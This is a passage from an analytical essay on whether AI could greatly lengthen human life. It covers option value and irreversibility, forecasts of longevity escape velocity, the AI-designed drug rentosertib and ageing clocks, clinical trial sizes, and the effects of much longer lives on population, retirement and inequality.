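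The philosopher Adam Elga objects to using a range of probabilities in this way. Suppose someone offers two bets in quick succession on whether it will rain. The first pays $15 if it stays dry and costs $10 if it rains. The second pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it stays dry. Anyone who accepts both is certain to gain $5. But if the chance of rain could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, the expected value of each bet ranges from −$2.50 to +$7.50. Maximality then lets a person turn down both bets, one after the other, and miss a certain gain. Mogensen answers that two choices can each be rational even if making both is not. This answer has a serious drawback, since people usually have to make decisions about AI one at a time.

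It is also unclear which probabilities count as reasonable. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that probability assignments become gradually less plausible, with no sharp boundary between reasonable and unreasonable ones. But maximality needs a boundary. If 999 assignments favour one policy and a single extreme one favours another, both policies are permissible only if the extreme assignment counts as reasonable. A rule that gave more weight to better-supported probabilities would avoid this problem and probably favour one policy more often.

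Someone could instead choose the policy with the best worst case, which in the table is slowing down and studying the effects. Mogensen finds this too pessimistic, because people would have to act as if the worst estimate were always correct. He does not insist on maximality either. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities are right after all, but cannot find a convincing theory that supports them without understating people's uncertainty.

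### Keeping options open

Many people conclude that if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, it is best to avoid steps that cannot be reversed. Suppose an irreversible decision is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, so making it now has an expected value of zero. If people could wait until they knew which it was, and waiting lost 1 unit of value, they would go ahead only if the decision was good, and waiting would have an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. The difference between the two expected values is called option value. People can benefit from it without knowing in advance what they will learn, as long as they learn it while they can still act on it.

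This is a strong argument against value lock-in, since a government that fixes its laws forever cannot respond to anything it learns later. It is also a reason to prefer reversible uses of AI to irreversible ones when the direct benefits are similar.

But waiting has unforeseen effects of its own. If their average value is W, waiting is worth 4 + W in the example, and W is as hard to estimate as the value of any other catch-all. A reader in an online discussion of Mogensen's paper suggests that a group saving its money until it knows how to do the most good may attract the attention of people with enough political or military power to take it. Similarly, a country that slows AI down may lose its lead to a less careful one.

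A defender of waiting can answer that people can usually stop waiting if it starts to go badly, but they cannot undo an irreversible decision. This is a general reason to expect W to be less bad than the surprises from acting at once, even though nobody can say what any of these surprises will be. The answer fails when the harm from waiting is also permanent or appears too late for anyone to respond.

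Delaying a life-extending treatment and offering it both involve irreversible losses. If a government delays the treatment for twenty years, society can still decide later whether to use it, but most people who are now 90 will have died. If the government offers it to everyone at once, those people keep their chance of a longer life, but society can no longer easily withdraw it. The government could offer it first to the very old, who have the least time to wait. This would save some of them and leave the wider decision open, at least until the first patients had lived long enough to form a powerful group of voters.

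## Whether AI can lengthen life greatly, and how soon

The case for speeding up AI to lengthen lives is weak if AI cannot produce a treatment for ageing before most people alive today die. Some leaders of AI companies expect such a treatment in the 2030s. Nobody has yet shown that any drug slows ageing in people, so their forecasts rely on past trends, animal experiments and a few small trials.

### A century of biology in ten years

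In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That period would start when "powerful AI" arrives, meaning AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs as millions of copies. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, in which case the medical results would follow between 2031 and 2036.

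He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since most of these discoveries do not depend on each other, millions of AI researchers could pursue many of them at once. He concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. But he is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

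The most radical result that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei lists as likely is a doubling of the human lifespan. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, so he calls a second doubling, to 150, "on trend". He also points out that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, and that some turtles live for 200 years. He said at the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that AI might achieve the doubling in five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

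A life expectancy of 150 is on trend only if progress multiplies lifespans rather than adding a fixed number of years. Life expectancy rose by 35 years in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75. Another 35 years would bring it to 110, whereas doubling it would bring it to 150.

The first doubling also did not require anyone to age more slowly. If 40 per cent of people die at the age of 2 and everyone else dies at 65, saving all the children raises life expectancy from about 40 to 65. Amodei acknowledges that the second doubling would need different treatments. If so, the success of vaccines and clean water is poor evidence that those treatments will work. The results in rats are better evidence, because the drugs changed how long adult animals live, though a drug that adds a year to a rat's life may not add decades to a person's.

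### Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which life expectancy starts to rise by more than one year per year. From then on, medicine would add to people's remaining years faster than they used them up. De Grey's 2004 essay is named after this idea.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects the world to reach this point around 2032, as Gefen (2026) reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*. Kurzweil thinks biology is becoming a branch of computing. Researchers used to test a limited number of molecules by hand, but AI can screen millions and suggest which ones to try. He does not expect immortality, since people would still die in accidents, disasters and wars. Gefen notes that most work on slowing ageing is still in cell studies, animal experiments or early human trials, and that Kurzweil has set ambitious dates before.

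The science writer Andrew Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, makes a more cautious case. Medicine only has to cure whatever would have killed a person next, not everything at once. A child born in the 1950s might have escaped polio because of a new vaccine, avoided a heart attack in the 2000s because of statins, and lived long enough to get a new cancer treatment in the 2020s. The average person in the world today is about 30 and has more than 40 years left, which gives medicine a long time to improve.

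Suppose a woman has 40 years left at today's death rates. If medicine adds two months to her remaining life every year, which is roughly the recent trend, she will live another 40/(1 − 1/6), or 48 years. If it adds six months a year, she will live another 80 years, and if it adds eleven months, another 480. At twelve months a year, known as escape velocity, her remaining time never runs out. Most of the benefit comes only when progress is very close to escape velocity, which is about six times the current rate.

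How much people gain from reaching escape velocity also depends heavily on their age at the time. Suppose medicine then keeps each person's yearly risk of death from rising but cannot lower it. On the fitted curve for American men from the first section, a man who reaches this point at 40 has an even chance of living another 400 years. The figure is 170 years at 50, 73 at 60, 31 at 70 and 13 at 80. A man who is 80 in 2032 would therefore gain little from escape velocity unless medicine could also make him younger. This supports Steele's focus on people under 50, although it does not show that they will reach escape velocity in time.

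His examples of recent progress are impressive. In a trial of 12 people with type 1 diabetes, 10 no longer needed insulin injections after receiving cells grown from stem cells. A single treatment that edits a gene in the liver has greatly reduced people's cholesterol. A vaccine made individually for each patient has shown good results against melanoma. But these treatments all target particular diseases, and curing diseases one by one adds surprisingly little to life expectancy.

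### How much curing diseases would add

Halving the risk of death at every age adds only about 8 years to life expectancy, because that is how long the risk takes to double. The same reasoning works for any disease. If a disease causes a share s of deaths at every age, a cure multiplies the mortality hazard by 1 − s and adds about

ln(1/(1 − s))/β

years, where β is again 0.085 per year.

| Share of deaths prevented at every age | Years added to life expectancy |
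|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 99% | 54 |
| 99.7% | 68 |

A complete cure for cancer would add less than three years to life expectancy in the United States. Many patients would gain far more, but cancer causes only about a fifth of deaths, and the people it saved would soon face the high risks of heart disease, stroke and dementia that come with old age.

To raise life expectancy from about 80 to 150 in this way, doctors would have to prevent 99.7 per cent of all deaths at every age. Preventing 90 per cent would raise it only to about 107. This is a problem for forecasts that treat the end of disease and the end of ageing as the same thing. Steele quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that the end of disease is "within reach", perhaps within a decade. Amodei expects AI to eliminate most cancer and infections and to prevent Alzheimer's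 disease, but both men's predictions could come true without anyone living to 150.

Slower ageing has a much larger effect because the risk of death never grows as high. For half of 40-year-old men to reach 150, their yearly risk of death would have to double about every 35 years instead of every 8, which means ageing at about a quarter of the present speed. Slower ageing is not enough for people who are already old, as the figures for men of 70 and 80 show. They would need treatments that reverse ageing. So would anyone hoping to live Bostrom's 1,400 years, because that figure assumes that everyone returns to the risk of a healthy 20-year-old.

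### Broken ceilings and slowing gains

Scientists have often predicted limits to life expectancy that it soon passed. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel collected these limits in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002). In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years. He had no data from New Zealand, where women's life expectancy had already passed that figure in 1921. On average, life expectancy passed a limit within five years of its publication. Oeppen and Vaupel also found that life expectancy in whichever country led the world had risen almost in a straight line for 160 years, by nearly three months a year, from about 45 among Swedish women in 1840 to almost 85 among Japanese women in 2000.

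One of the broken limits came from S. Jay Olshansky, an expert on ageing at the University of Illinois Chicago, and two colleagues. In 1990 they argued that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years unless someone found a way to slow ageing. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996.

Olshansky has since found evidence that progress is slowing. In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), he and his colleagues studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and in Hong Kong and the United States. Overall, life expectancy rose more slowly than before. They estimate that no more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to live to 100. In an interview with Gizmodo, Olshansky asked people to stop telling the public that everyone would live to 100, 120 or 150.

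The slowdown is to be expected, because once few children die, further gains have to come from helping old people live longer, and each death prevented at 85 adds only a few years. The earlier steady rise in life expectancy lasted so long partly because medicine moved from saving children to saving the middle-aged and then the old, but there is no later stage of life to move on to.

Neither study refutes Amodei, since he predicts treatments that greatly slow ageing, and Olshansky and his colleagues make an exception for such treatments. But even the more hopeful study gives little support to the idea that reaching 150 would continue the past trend. At three months a year, a century of progress adds 25 years. If AI compressed that century into a decade, record life expectancy would rise from about 85 to about 110. Reaching 150 would take 260 years at the ordinary rate, or 26 years at ten times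 that rate.

Alex Zhavoronkov runs Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to design drugs, so he has a commercial interest in high hopes for AI medicine. Yet in *Insilico’s Co-CEO Has Big Hopes*, a *Wall Street Journal* interview by Negrin Ochoa (2026), he called the idea that AI will soon double lifespans "absolute nonsense". He said that in 150 years of research, no drug had been clinically proven to extend life. This is right about drugs meant to slow ageing, but too strong if it includes drugs that prevent deaths from particular diseases, such as statins and antibiotics. He thinks that, at best, medicine might be able to turn back a person's biological age somewhat within the next decade or so, a hope he bases partly on a drug from his own company.

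### An AI-designed drug and six ageing clocks

The drug is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs and mostly affects old people. Insilico used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024), the company took about 18 months to go from the target to a molecule ready for final testing before human trials. Insilico then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

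*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the drug's first trial in patients, which randomly assigned 71 people to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients who took the highest daily dose all at once and fell by 20 millilitres in those on the placebo. The difference of about 119 millilitres is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the published margins of error imply a 95 per cent range from slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres. Insilico Medicine announced that a larger phase 3 trial, the last stage before approval, began in July 2026.

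The company also used the first trial to look for effects on ageing itself. An ageing clock is a computer model that estimates a person's age, or risk of death, from measurements of the body. To build one from proteins, researchers measure thousands of proteins in many people's blood and train a model to find the combination that best predicts age. If a man of 60 has the proteins of a typical 65-year-old, the clock gives his biological age as 65. In large populations, these clocks can predict who will fall ill or die sooner.

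In *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial*, Zhavoronkov and colleagues (2026) applied six clocks to blood samples from 42 of the 71 patients. They measured 2,841 proteins at the start and after two, four and twelve weeks. Patients on the drug looked younger than those on the placebo on all six clocks, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*. The effect was largest after four weeks, at about 2.7 to 3.5 years on several clocks. It had partly faded by week 12, although patients were still taking the drug.

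The changes in the ageing clocks are unlikely to be due to chance. Zhavoronkov and his colleagues made 54 comparisons, across six clocks, three doses and three later dates, and found 21 significant differences. When they shuffled the data at random, they found an average of 0.15. But the drug may have changed the clocks' readings by treating the lungs rather than by slowing ageing. Lung fibrosis causes inflammation throughout the body, which makes a patient's blood look older, so any drug that relieved the disease would make the blood look younger again.

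The researchers answered that changes in lung function explained little of the change in biological age. One of the study's reviewers was unconvinced, because a patient's inflammation or metabolism could improve while lung function stayed the same. The reviewer concluded that a drug that only treated the disease could have produced all the results. The reviewer also worried that the analysis left out patients who had stopped treatment because of severe side effects, which could make the drug look better than it is. In response, the researchers toned down their claims and now call the study exploratory.

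Some experts put more weight on the agreement between the clocks. The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt told The Next Web that it convinced him because the clocks share neither features nor training data. The reviewer disagreed, noting that many of the clocks use the same proteins. Even independent clocks could not have shown why their readings changed, just as six thermometers can confirm that a patient's fever has gone down without showing whether the infection has gone or the patient has taken an aspirin. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, similarly finds the agreement interesting but says it "is not proof".

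### Why a younger reading may not mean a longer life

An ageing clock can predict age very accurately and still be wrong about whether a treatment works. A clock trained on photographs would use grey hair as a sign of greater age and earlier death. It would then rate people as younger after they dyed their hair, even though dye doesn't affect the causes of ageing. Some blood proteins may also be only signs of ageing, while others may contribute to it or help the body resist it. If a drug suppressed a protein that old people produce to repair damage, a clock could show them getting younger while their health got worse.

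Researchers do not yet know which proteins are which. Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* explains that any clock might overestimate or underestimate a treatment's effect, and that nobody can know in advance which. Different clocks can also give different results for the same people. In a trial described by Science Japan, 19 patients took another drug, TM5614, for four months. One clock, based on chemical marks on their DNA, showed them getting 3.4 years younger on average, while a second version of the same clock showed 1.9 years.

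Researchers could trust a clock more if treatments that made people younger by its measure also made them live longer. But to check this, they would need at least one treatment that makes people live longer, and they would need to follow patients long enough to find out. Amodei thinks a reliable measure of ageing may be the most important missing tool. Once regulators accepted such a measure, companies would design drugs specifically to change it, and it would have to stay accurate even then. Bozrova (2026), in *From snake oil to biohacking*, reports that in March 2026 the American research agency ARPA-H gave $144 million to projects that develop measures of ageing and test drugs to slow it.

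### Turning old cells young

A more ambitious approach is to make old cells young again. Nerve cells and skin cells carry the same genes, but different genes are active in each. Chemical marks on the DNA help control which genes are active, and the pattern of marks changes with age. In 2006 the biologist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four proteins could turn adult mouse cells into stem cells much like those of an early embryo. This also removes many signs of age from the cells. But a nerve cell that has become a stem cell no longer works as a nerve cell, and stem cells in the wrong part of the body can form tumours. In partial reprogramming, researchers therefore use fewer of the proteins or stop the process early, so that cells lose some signs of age but keep their function.

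The first human trial began in April 2026, when a doctor in California injected a treatment called ER-100 into the eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma. ER-100 carries instructions for three of Yamanaka's four proteins and omits the one best known for promoting cancer. According to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026), the biologist David Sinclair and his former student Yuancheng Ryan Lu developed it, and Sinclair has reported success in mice and nonhuman primates. The trial will include 12 glaucoma patients, may last up to five years and is designed only to test whether the treatment is safe.

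Sinclair's team chose the eye partly because it is enclosed, so the treatment is less likely to affect the rest of the body. For the same reason, the trial can show little about lifespan. Improvement in the man's sight would be good evidence that partial reprogramming can repair old human tissue, but repairing an optic nerve barely changes his risk of dying. To lengthen his life by decades, doctors would have to treat his heart, blood vessels, brain and immune system too, without causing cancer in any of them.

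AI is already helping with one part of this work. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that one of its models had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins for the company Retro Biosciences. In laboratory dishes, the new versions raised certain signs of stem cells more than 50 times as much as the natural proteins did. OpenAI has some stake in the result, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, invested in Retro in 2022. The experiment shows that AI can design much more powerful proteins of this kind, but not that they are safer. It mainly measured how readily adult cells turn into stem cells, a change that partial reprogramming has to avoid in a patient.

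### How long proof would take

AI can speed up the search for targets, the design of molecules and proteins, and the planning of trials, but a trial that follows people from age 70 to 80 still takes ten years. AI shortened the search for the molecule rentosertib, for example, but the drug still had to go through the usual series of trials. Zhavoronkov expects that proving an effect on ageing would take a decade, even if regulators approve the drug for lung disease.

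Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. When a treatment works very well, trials go much faster. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

The fitted mortality curve makes it possible to test this reply. Suppose men aged 70 join a trial in which half get a placebo. Without treatment, about 130 in 1,000 would die within five years. The table shows the total number of men the trial would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in deaths at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

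| What the treatment does | Deaths per 1,000 treated men in five years | Men needed for a five-year trial | Men needed for a ten-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes them 3 years younger, after which they age normally | 102 | 4,200 | 1,800 |
| Halves the speed of ageing from then on | 117 | 20,000 | 2,100 |
| Stops ageing completely | 105 | 5,600 | 600 |
| Makes them 30 years younger, after which they age normally | 11 | 140 | 50 |

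The reply is correct for treatments that reverse decades of ageing, but not for treatments that slow it. A trial of 850 men could detect the effect in the last row within a year. But even if a drug halved the speed of ageing, a five-year trial of 10,000 men would have only about an even chance of detecting it, because the drug's benefits grow over time and are still small after five years. AI could help choose better participants, but there would still be too few deaths in those years to show the effect reliably.

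Trials that start with older people give faster results because more of them die each year. About 5 per cent of 80-year-old men die within a year. If a treatment gave them the bodies of 50-year-olds, about 0.4 per cent would. With 180 men in each group, researchers would expect nine or ten deaths over a year in the placebo group and about one in the treatment group. A trial like this, which measures deaths among old people who don't all have the same disease, is the earliest way to settle whether medicine can greatly reduce the risks of old age. It would not show whether the treatment kept working for decades, but it would be the first good test of ageing clocks. A clock that correctly predicted the fall in deaths could help researchers judge later treatments within months.

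No treatment is ready for such a trial. The ER-100 trial could run until 2031, one year before Kurzweil expects longevity escape velocity, and a version for the whole body would need its own safety tests. AI might find a better treatment sooner. If it found one that reversed decades of ageing, trials could take only a few years, so reaching longevity escape velocity in the 2030s is possible. If it found only treatments that slow ageing, doctors might be prescribing them in the 2030s without knowing how much longer their patients would live.

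No equally quick result could show that large gains are impossible. A failed trial would rule out only one treatment. Steele mentions several studies that put the limit of human life at around 150 years, but they can use data only from people who have had no treatment for ageing. The limit Dublin set in 1928 had a similar weakness, since he could not include countries whose data he had never seen.

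## What much longer lives would do to population, work and wealth

If AI leads to a treatment for ageing, people can calculate some of the consequences in advance. Population depends on births and deaths, and the cost of pensions depends on how long people work and how long they live afterwards. But each calculation needs an assumption about what people would do with longer lives, such as how many children they would have, and nobody has ever lived to 150.

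### Population without ageing

In 2010 the demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova projected how Sweden's population would change over a century if people stopped ageing. They chose Sweden because its records are unusually detailed and accurate. Sweden had 9 million people in 2005. The table gives their results as More reports them in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*.

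| Assumption | Change in population by 2105 |
|---|---|
| Everyone ages as now | −33% |
| A tenth of people stop ageing | −28% |
| A tenth stop ageing at first, and another 1% of people join them each year until only 5% refuse | about −13% |
| Everyone stops ageing at 60 | +22% |
| From 60 on, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a 10-year-old | +22% |
| The same, but from 40 on | +47% |

Even the largest increase is small by past standards, since the world's population has roughly quadrupled in the last hundred years. In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, the two demographers explain that if women have fewer than two children on average, a population cannot grow explosively and instead approaches an upper limit.

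If couples average 1.5 children, 100 people in 50 couples will have 75 children, about 56 grandchildren, 42 great-grandchildren and so on. Even if nobody ever dies, the total will never exceed 100/(1 − 0.75) = 400. With two children per couple, each generation adds another 100 people and the population grows without limit. The table assumes that nobody dies and that parents are 30 when their children are born.

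| Children per couple | People after 90 years | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 273 | 400 |
| 1.9 | 371 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 400 | none |
| 2.5 | 577 | none |

A real population would grow less than this, because many of its members have already had their children. If 300 people are divided equally into children, parents and grandparents, only the youngest 100 have yet to have children. At 1.5 children per couple, their descendants would eventually number 300, so the population would double rather than quadruple.

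Current birth rates suggest that many countries would have such a limit. Two-thirds of the world's people live where women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, according to Fortune (2025). Bennett (2026) points out in *We could soon radically extend the human lifespan. Here’s why we shouldn’t* that Japan's life expectancy has risen from below 70 in the 1960s to 84, while its birth rate has fallen from over two children per woman to about one. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* infers from this pattern that longer lives will probably lighten the burden of population.

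Past gains in lifespan are weak evidence of how radical life extension would affect population. Japanese women gained their extra years mostly after the age at which they could have children, whereas a treatment for ageing might also extend fertility. Couples who now average 1.5 children would reach two if half of them had one more child during an extra century of life. But people might put off having children. If parents were 60 on average instead of 30, a population with two children per couple would grow half as fast. Nobody can calculate which effect would be larger.

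Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues (2015), in *Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence*, used a global model to study these effects. They assumed that, from 2020 to 2040, new treatments would spread everywhere, nearly eliminate deaths from disease and keep people fertile at any age. *A World Without Aging*, a video about the study, gives the resulting populations for 2100: 11.6 billion with one child per woman, 14.8 billion with 1.9, and almost 20 billion with three. With ordinary ageing, the model gave 10.1 billion. Ending ageing added less than 5 billion people to the main forecast, while raising births from one to three per woman added about 8 billion.

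In the 14.8 billion case, 10 per cent of people would be undernourished in 2100, compared with 4 per cent if people aged as usual. Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* (2015) objects that the model leaves out most new technology, and that if run in the 1930s it would have missed the later rise in crop yields. This is a good objection if AI brings about the treatment, because it would probably speed up research on food and energy too.

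In shrinking countries, longer lives could slow population decline sooner than larger families could. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compares the two for each country. Bulgaria had 6.9 million people in 2021, and the United Nations expects it to have 5.5 million in 2050. Its 2050 population would be 6.3 million if Bulgarians died at Japanese rates, but only 5.9 million if their birth rate rose immediately to replacement level. However, where families stay small, longer lives only postpone the decline, because people would still die in accidents. In *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, Kuruc and Manley expect that 20 more years of life for everyone from 2050 would delay the peak in world population from 2086 to about 2100.

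### Retiring at 117

Someone who works from 20 to 65 and dies at 80 has one year of retirement for every three years of work. If they lived to 150 and still retired at 65, they would have almost two years of retirement for every year of work. To keep the old ratio, they would have to work for three-quarters of their 130 adult years and retire at about 117.

This would give a country three workers for each pensioner only if every generation were the same size. If couples averaged 1.5 children, older generations would be larger than younger ones, and the country would need a retirement age of about 130 to keep that ratio.

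Hughes and his colleagues also found that people would have to retire much later. With the retirement age unchanged, the gap between what retired people consumed and the money available for it reached 30 to 44 per cent of world output in 2100, according to *A World Without Aging*. They could close most of the gap only by raising the retirement age to between 114 and 118. Even then, Fight Aging! reports, savings had to rise from 22 to 29 per cent of output and public pensions from 6 to 14 per cent.

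A country could instead let people retire when they have a fixed number of years left. *Faster Increases in Human Life Expectancy Could Lead to Slower Population Aging* counts Germans as old once their remaining life expectancy falls below 15 years, and finds that by this measure the population ages more slowly if lifespans rise faster. Under such a rule, someone who will die at 150 would retire at 135, after more than seven years of work for each year of retirement. Voters would probably prefer to retire at 117, which would give them 33 years of retirement. These retirement ages all assume that the extra years are healthy. If people lived to 150 but could not work after 70, no retirement age would make their pensions affordable.

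Interest would make it easier for one person to retire early. Suppose someone wants to spend the same amount in every year of adult life, and their savings earn 3 per cent a year after inflation. To retire at 65, they would need to save about 11 per cent of their pay if they lived to 80 and about 25 per cent if they lived to 150. Without interest, the figures would be 25 and 65 per cent. But if everyone saved this much, the return would probably fall below 3 per cent, and the people and machines still working would have to produce everything that a large retired population consumed.

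Longer lives would also keep wealth with the same people for longer. At a 3 per cent annual return, $10,000 invested at age 30 grows to about $44,000 by age 80 and $347,000 by age 150. A child whose parent is 30 years older now inherits at about 50, but would inherit at 120 if the parent lived to 150. Governments would have to wait just as long to collect inheritance tax.

Promotion would also slow down. If managers hold senior jobs from 45 to 65, about 5 per cent of those jobs become vacant each year. If they stay until 117, only 1.4 per cent do. New jobs could make up part of the difference. If the number of senior jobs grew by 2 per cent a year, annual openings would fall from about 7 to 3.4 per cent of senior jobs, which would roughly halve a young employee's chances of promotion. The same arithmetic applies to political offices and professorships, where slow turnover could do more harm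 than it does in a company.

On the other hand, people who were stuck could start again. Someone who trained as an engineer from 70 to 75 would still have 42 years of work ahead. We can't tell from these calculations whether many people would want a second or third career, or whether employers would hire 75-year-old trainees.

### What slower ageing is worth

Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, estimate that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and ten years $367 trillion. Sinclair, a biologist, helped develop the eye treatment ER-100, so he has an interest in high estimates.

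These figures are what people would be willing to pay for the improvement, not forecasts of economic growth. The estimate starts from the "value of a statistical life", which government agencies use to decide how much to spend on preventing a death. Economists infer it from choices such as how much extra pay people demand for dangerous work. Scott and his colleagues set it at an average of $11.5 million for Americans aged 25 to 65. They treat this as the total value of a person's remaining years. Each year's value depends on health, consumption and leisure, and later years count for less.

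Slower ageing raises the total because people are more likely to reach each later age and are healthier when they do. For a 40-year-old, an extra year of life from slower ageing is worth about one and a half times as much as one gained while health declines as it does now. The researchers then add up the gains for everyone alive in 2017 and for people born later. At an interest rate of 2 per cent, ten extra years are worth $7.2 trillion a year, or about a third of American GDP in 2019. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, a later study of several countries by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, puts the annual benefit of one extra year at 4 to 5 per cent of GDP.

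The result depends heavily on the assumptions. An earlier study valued a gain of 2.2 years at $7.1 trillion, while Scott and colleagues get $75 trillion for two years. When they count only people over 50 and adjust for the two studies' different discount rates and values of life, their figure falls to $21 trillion. They attribute the rest of the gap to the earlier study's assumption that the improvement arrives gradually.

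Their estimate leaves out the cost of the treatment and ignores differences in health and income between people. It also takes wages and interest rates as given, although a population that lived much longer could change both. Multiplying $38 trillion by 70 does not give the value of a life expectancy of 150, because in the model the thirtieth extra year is worth little more than half as much to a 40-year-old as the first, and the published figures do not go beyond the thirtieth year.

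Kuruc and Manley also estimate what longer lives would do to incomes. They consider a treatment that delays decline by 20 years, so that people live to 100 instead of 80 and the population becomes 25 per cent larger. If people work for 60 years instead of 40, the workforce grows by 50 per cent. Investment in machines and buildings should eventually keep pace, so output also grows by 50 per cent. Output per person is then 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 times as high, a gain of 20 per cent. (The paper says 25 per cent, which seems to be a slip.)

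They add another 25 per cent because larger populations can share fixed costs, such as roads, and produce more new ideas. Part of the evidence comes from Germany after the Second World War, where the Allies settled refugees in different areas almost at random. For each 1 per cent that a place gained in population, income per person eventually rose by 0.5 to 0.7 per cent. Together, the two gains would make people about 50 per cent richer (1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5).

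Most of the first gain depends on people working through all 20 extra years. If they work from age 20 to 80 instead of 20 to 65, which keeps one year of retirement for every three of work, the workforce grows by a third and output per person by only about 7 per cent. If they retire at the same age as before, output per person falls by 20 per cent, because 25 per cent more people share the same output. The second gain is uncertain too. Some German towns may have grown richer by attracting business from emptier ones, which the world as a whole cannot do. A study that Kuruc co-wrote, based on how population affects the supply of ideas, gives a lower estimate of 0.3 to 0.5 per cent.

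Kuruc and Manley also value the extra years themselves, at $100,000 to $150,000 for each healthy year. With this included, they conclude the treatment would be worth about as much as doubling everyone's income. The extra years would be valuable even if incomes did not rise, so this part of their case is more secure than the growth forecast.

### Who would get the treatment

The total value of longer lives would matter much less to people who could not get them. Blake (2025), in *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, asks what would happen to a democracy if treatments extended the lifespan from 80 to 160 years but went mainly to the rich. He argues that democracies need citizens who will sometimes accept less than they could get, because they take other people's interests seriously. People can lose this skill, and they maintain it partly by recognising that others lead lives much like their own.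 Rich and poor people all turn 30 and 50, for example, and feel similarly about it.

If the rich lived to 160 and the poor to about 80, turning 50 would mean different things to them, because a rich person would have 110 years left and a poor person about 30. Blake cites research that found wealthy people tended to attribute poverty to the failings of the poor, or even to something like a biological difference. Longer lives for the rich would create a real biological difference, and he fears the rich would then find it easier to regard the poor as another kind of creature. He does not think this is a conclusive reason to reject life extension. He also has no direct evidence that similar lifespans make people better citizens, so the size of the effect is unknown.

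The usual reply is that medicines become cheap and spread. Kuruc and Manley note that some people also got sanitation long before others, and nobody thinks the world would be better off without sanitation. Life expectancy in poor countries has caught up faster than income has. Insurers and public health systems would have a strong reason to pay for a treatment that saved them the cost of heart disease and dementia. The world's poorest people might also gain the most, since many depend on physical work and have no pension when their bodies fail.

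Evidence from past medicines supports both sides, because treatments do spread but large gaps can last for a lifetime. Blake points out that richer Americans have had better access to the new diabetes drugs known as GLP-1 agonists, and Bennett notes that people in some African countries still die two or three decades earlier than people in Japan.

How long a gap lasted would depend first on the price of treatment. In the model used by Hughes and his colleagues, even the richest countries could not afford to treat most people at $10,000 for each added year of healthy life. At $5,000, rich countries could afford it, and they would later save more on other medical care than they had spent. Poor countries would struggle even at a 95 per cent discount, because the remaining $250 per person each year would be a quarter of all income in a country where the average is $1,000.

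A pill that factories can mass-produce would probably become much cheaper once its patents expired. A treatment made from each patient's own cells would stay expensive for longer, because each one takes skilled work. A one-time treatment would be easier to provide than one that people must repeat for centuries, since a charity or foreign donor could pay for it once. If people had to keep repeating the treatment, a war or a budget cut could interrupt it and shorten their lives.

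Whether the treatment slows ageing or reverses it matters just as much. Suppose the rich get it 20 years before everyone else. If it makes old bodies young, a poor person who is 40 at the start can take it at 60 and catch up completely. If it only slows ageing, that person will remain physically older than a rich person of the same age for the rest of their life. Blake's worry is therefore strongest for an expensive treatment that people must take for life and that works best when they start young. A cheap pill that reversed ageing would divide rich and poor for a much shorter time, although people who died waiting for it would never benefit.

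### If AI does most of the work

AI that could produce such a treatment might also replace most human workers. The population limits would still hold, because they depend only on births and deaths. People without jobs would have more time to raise children but might also worry about supporting them, so the number of children might change.

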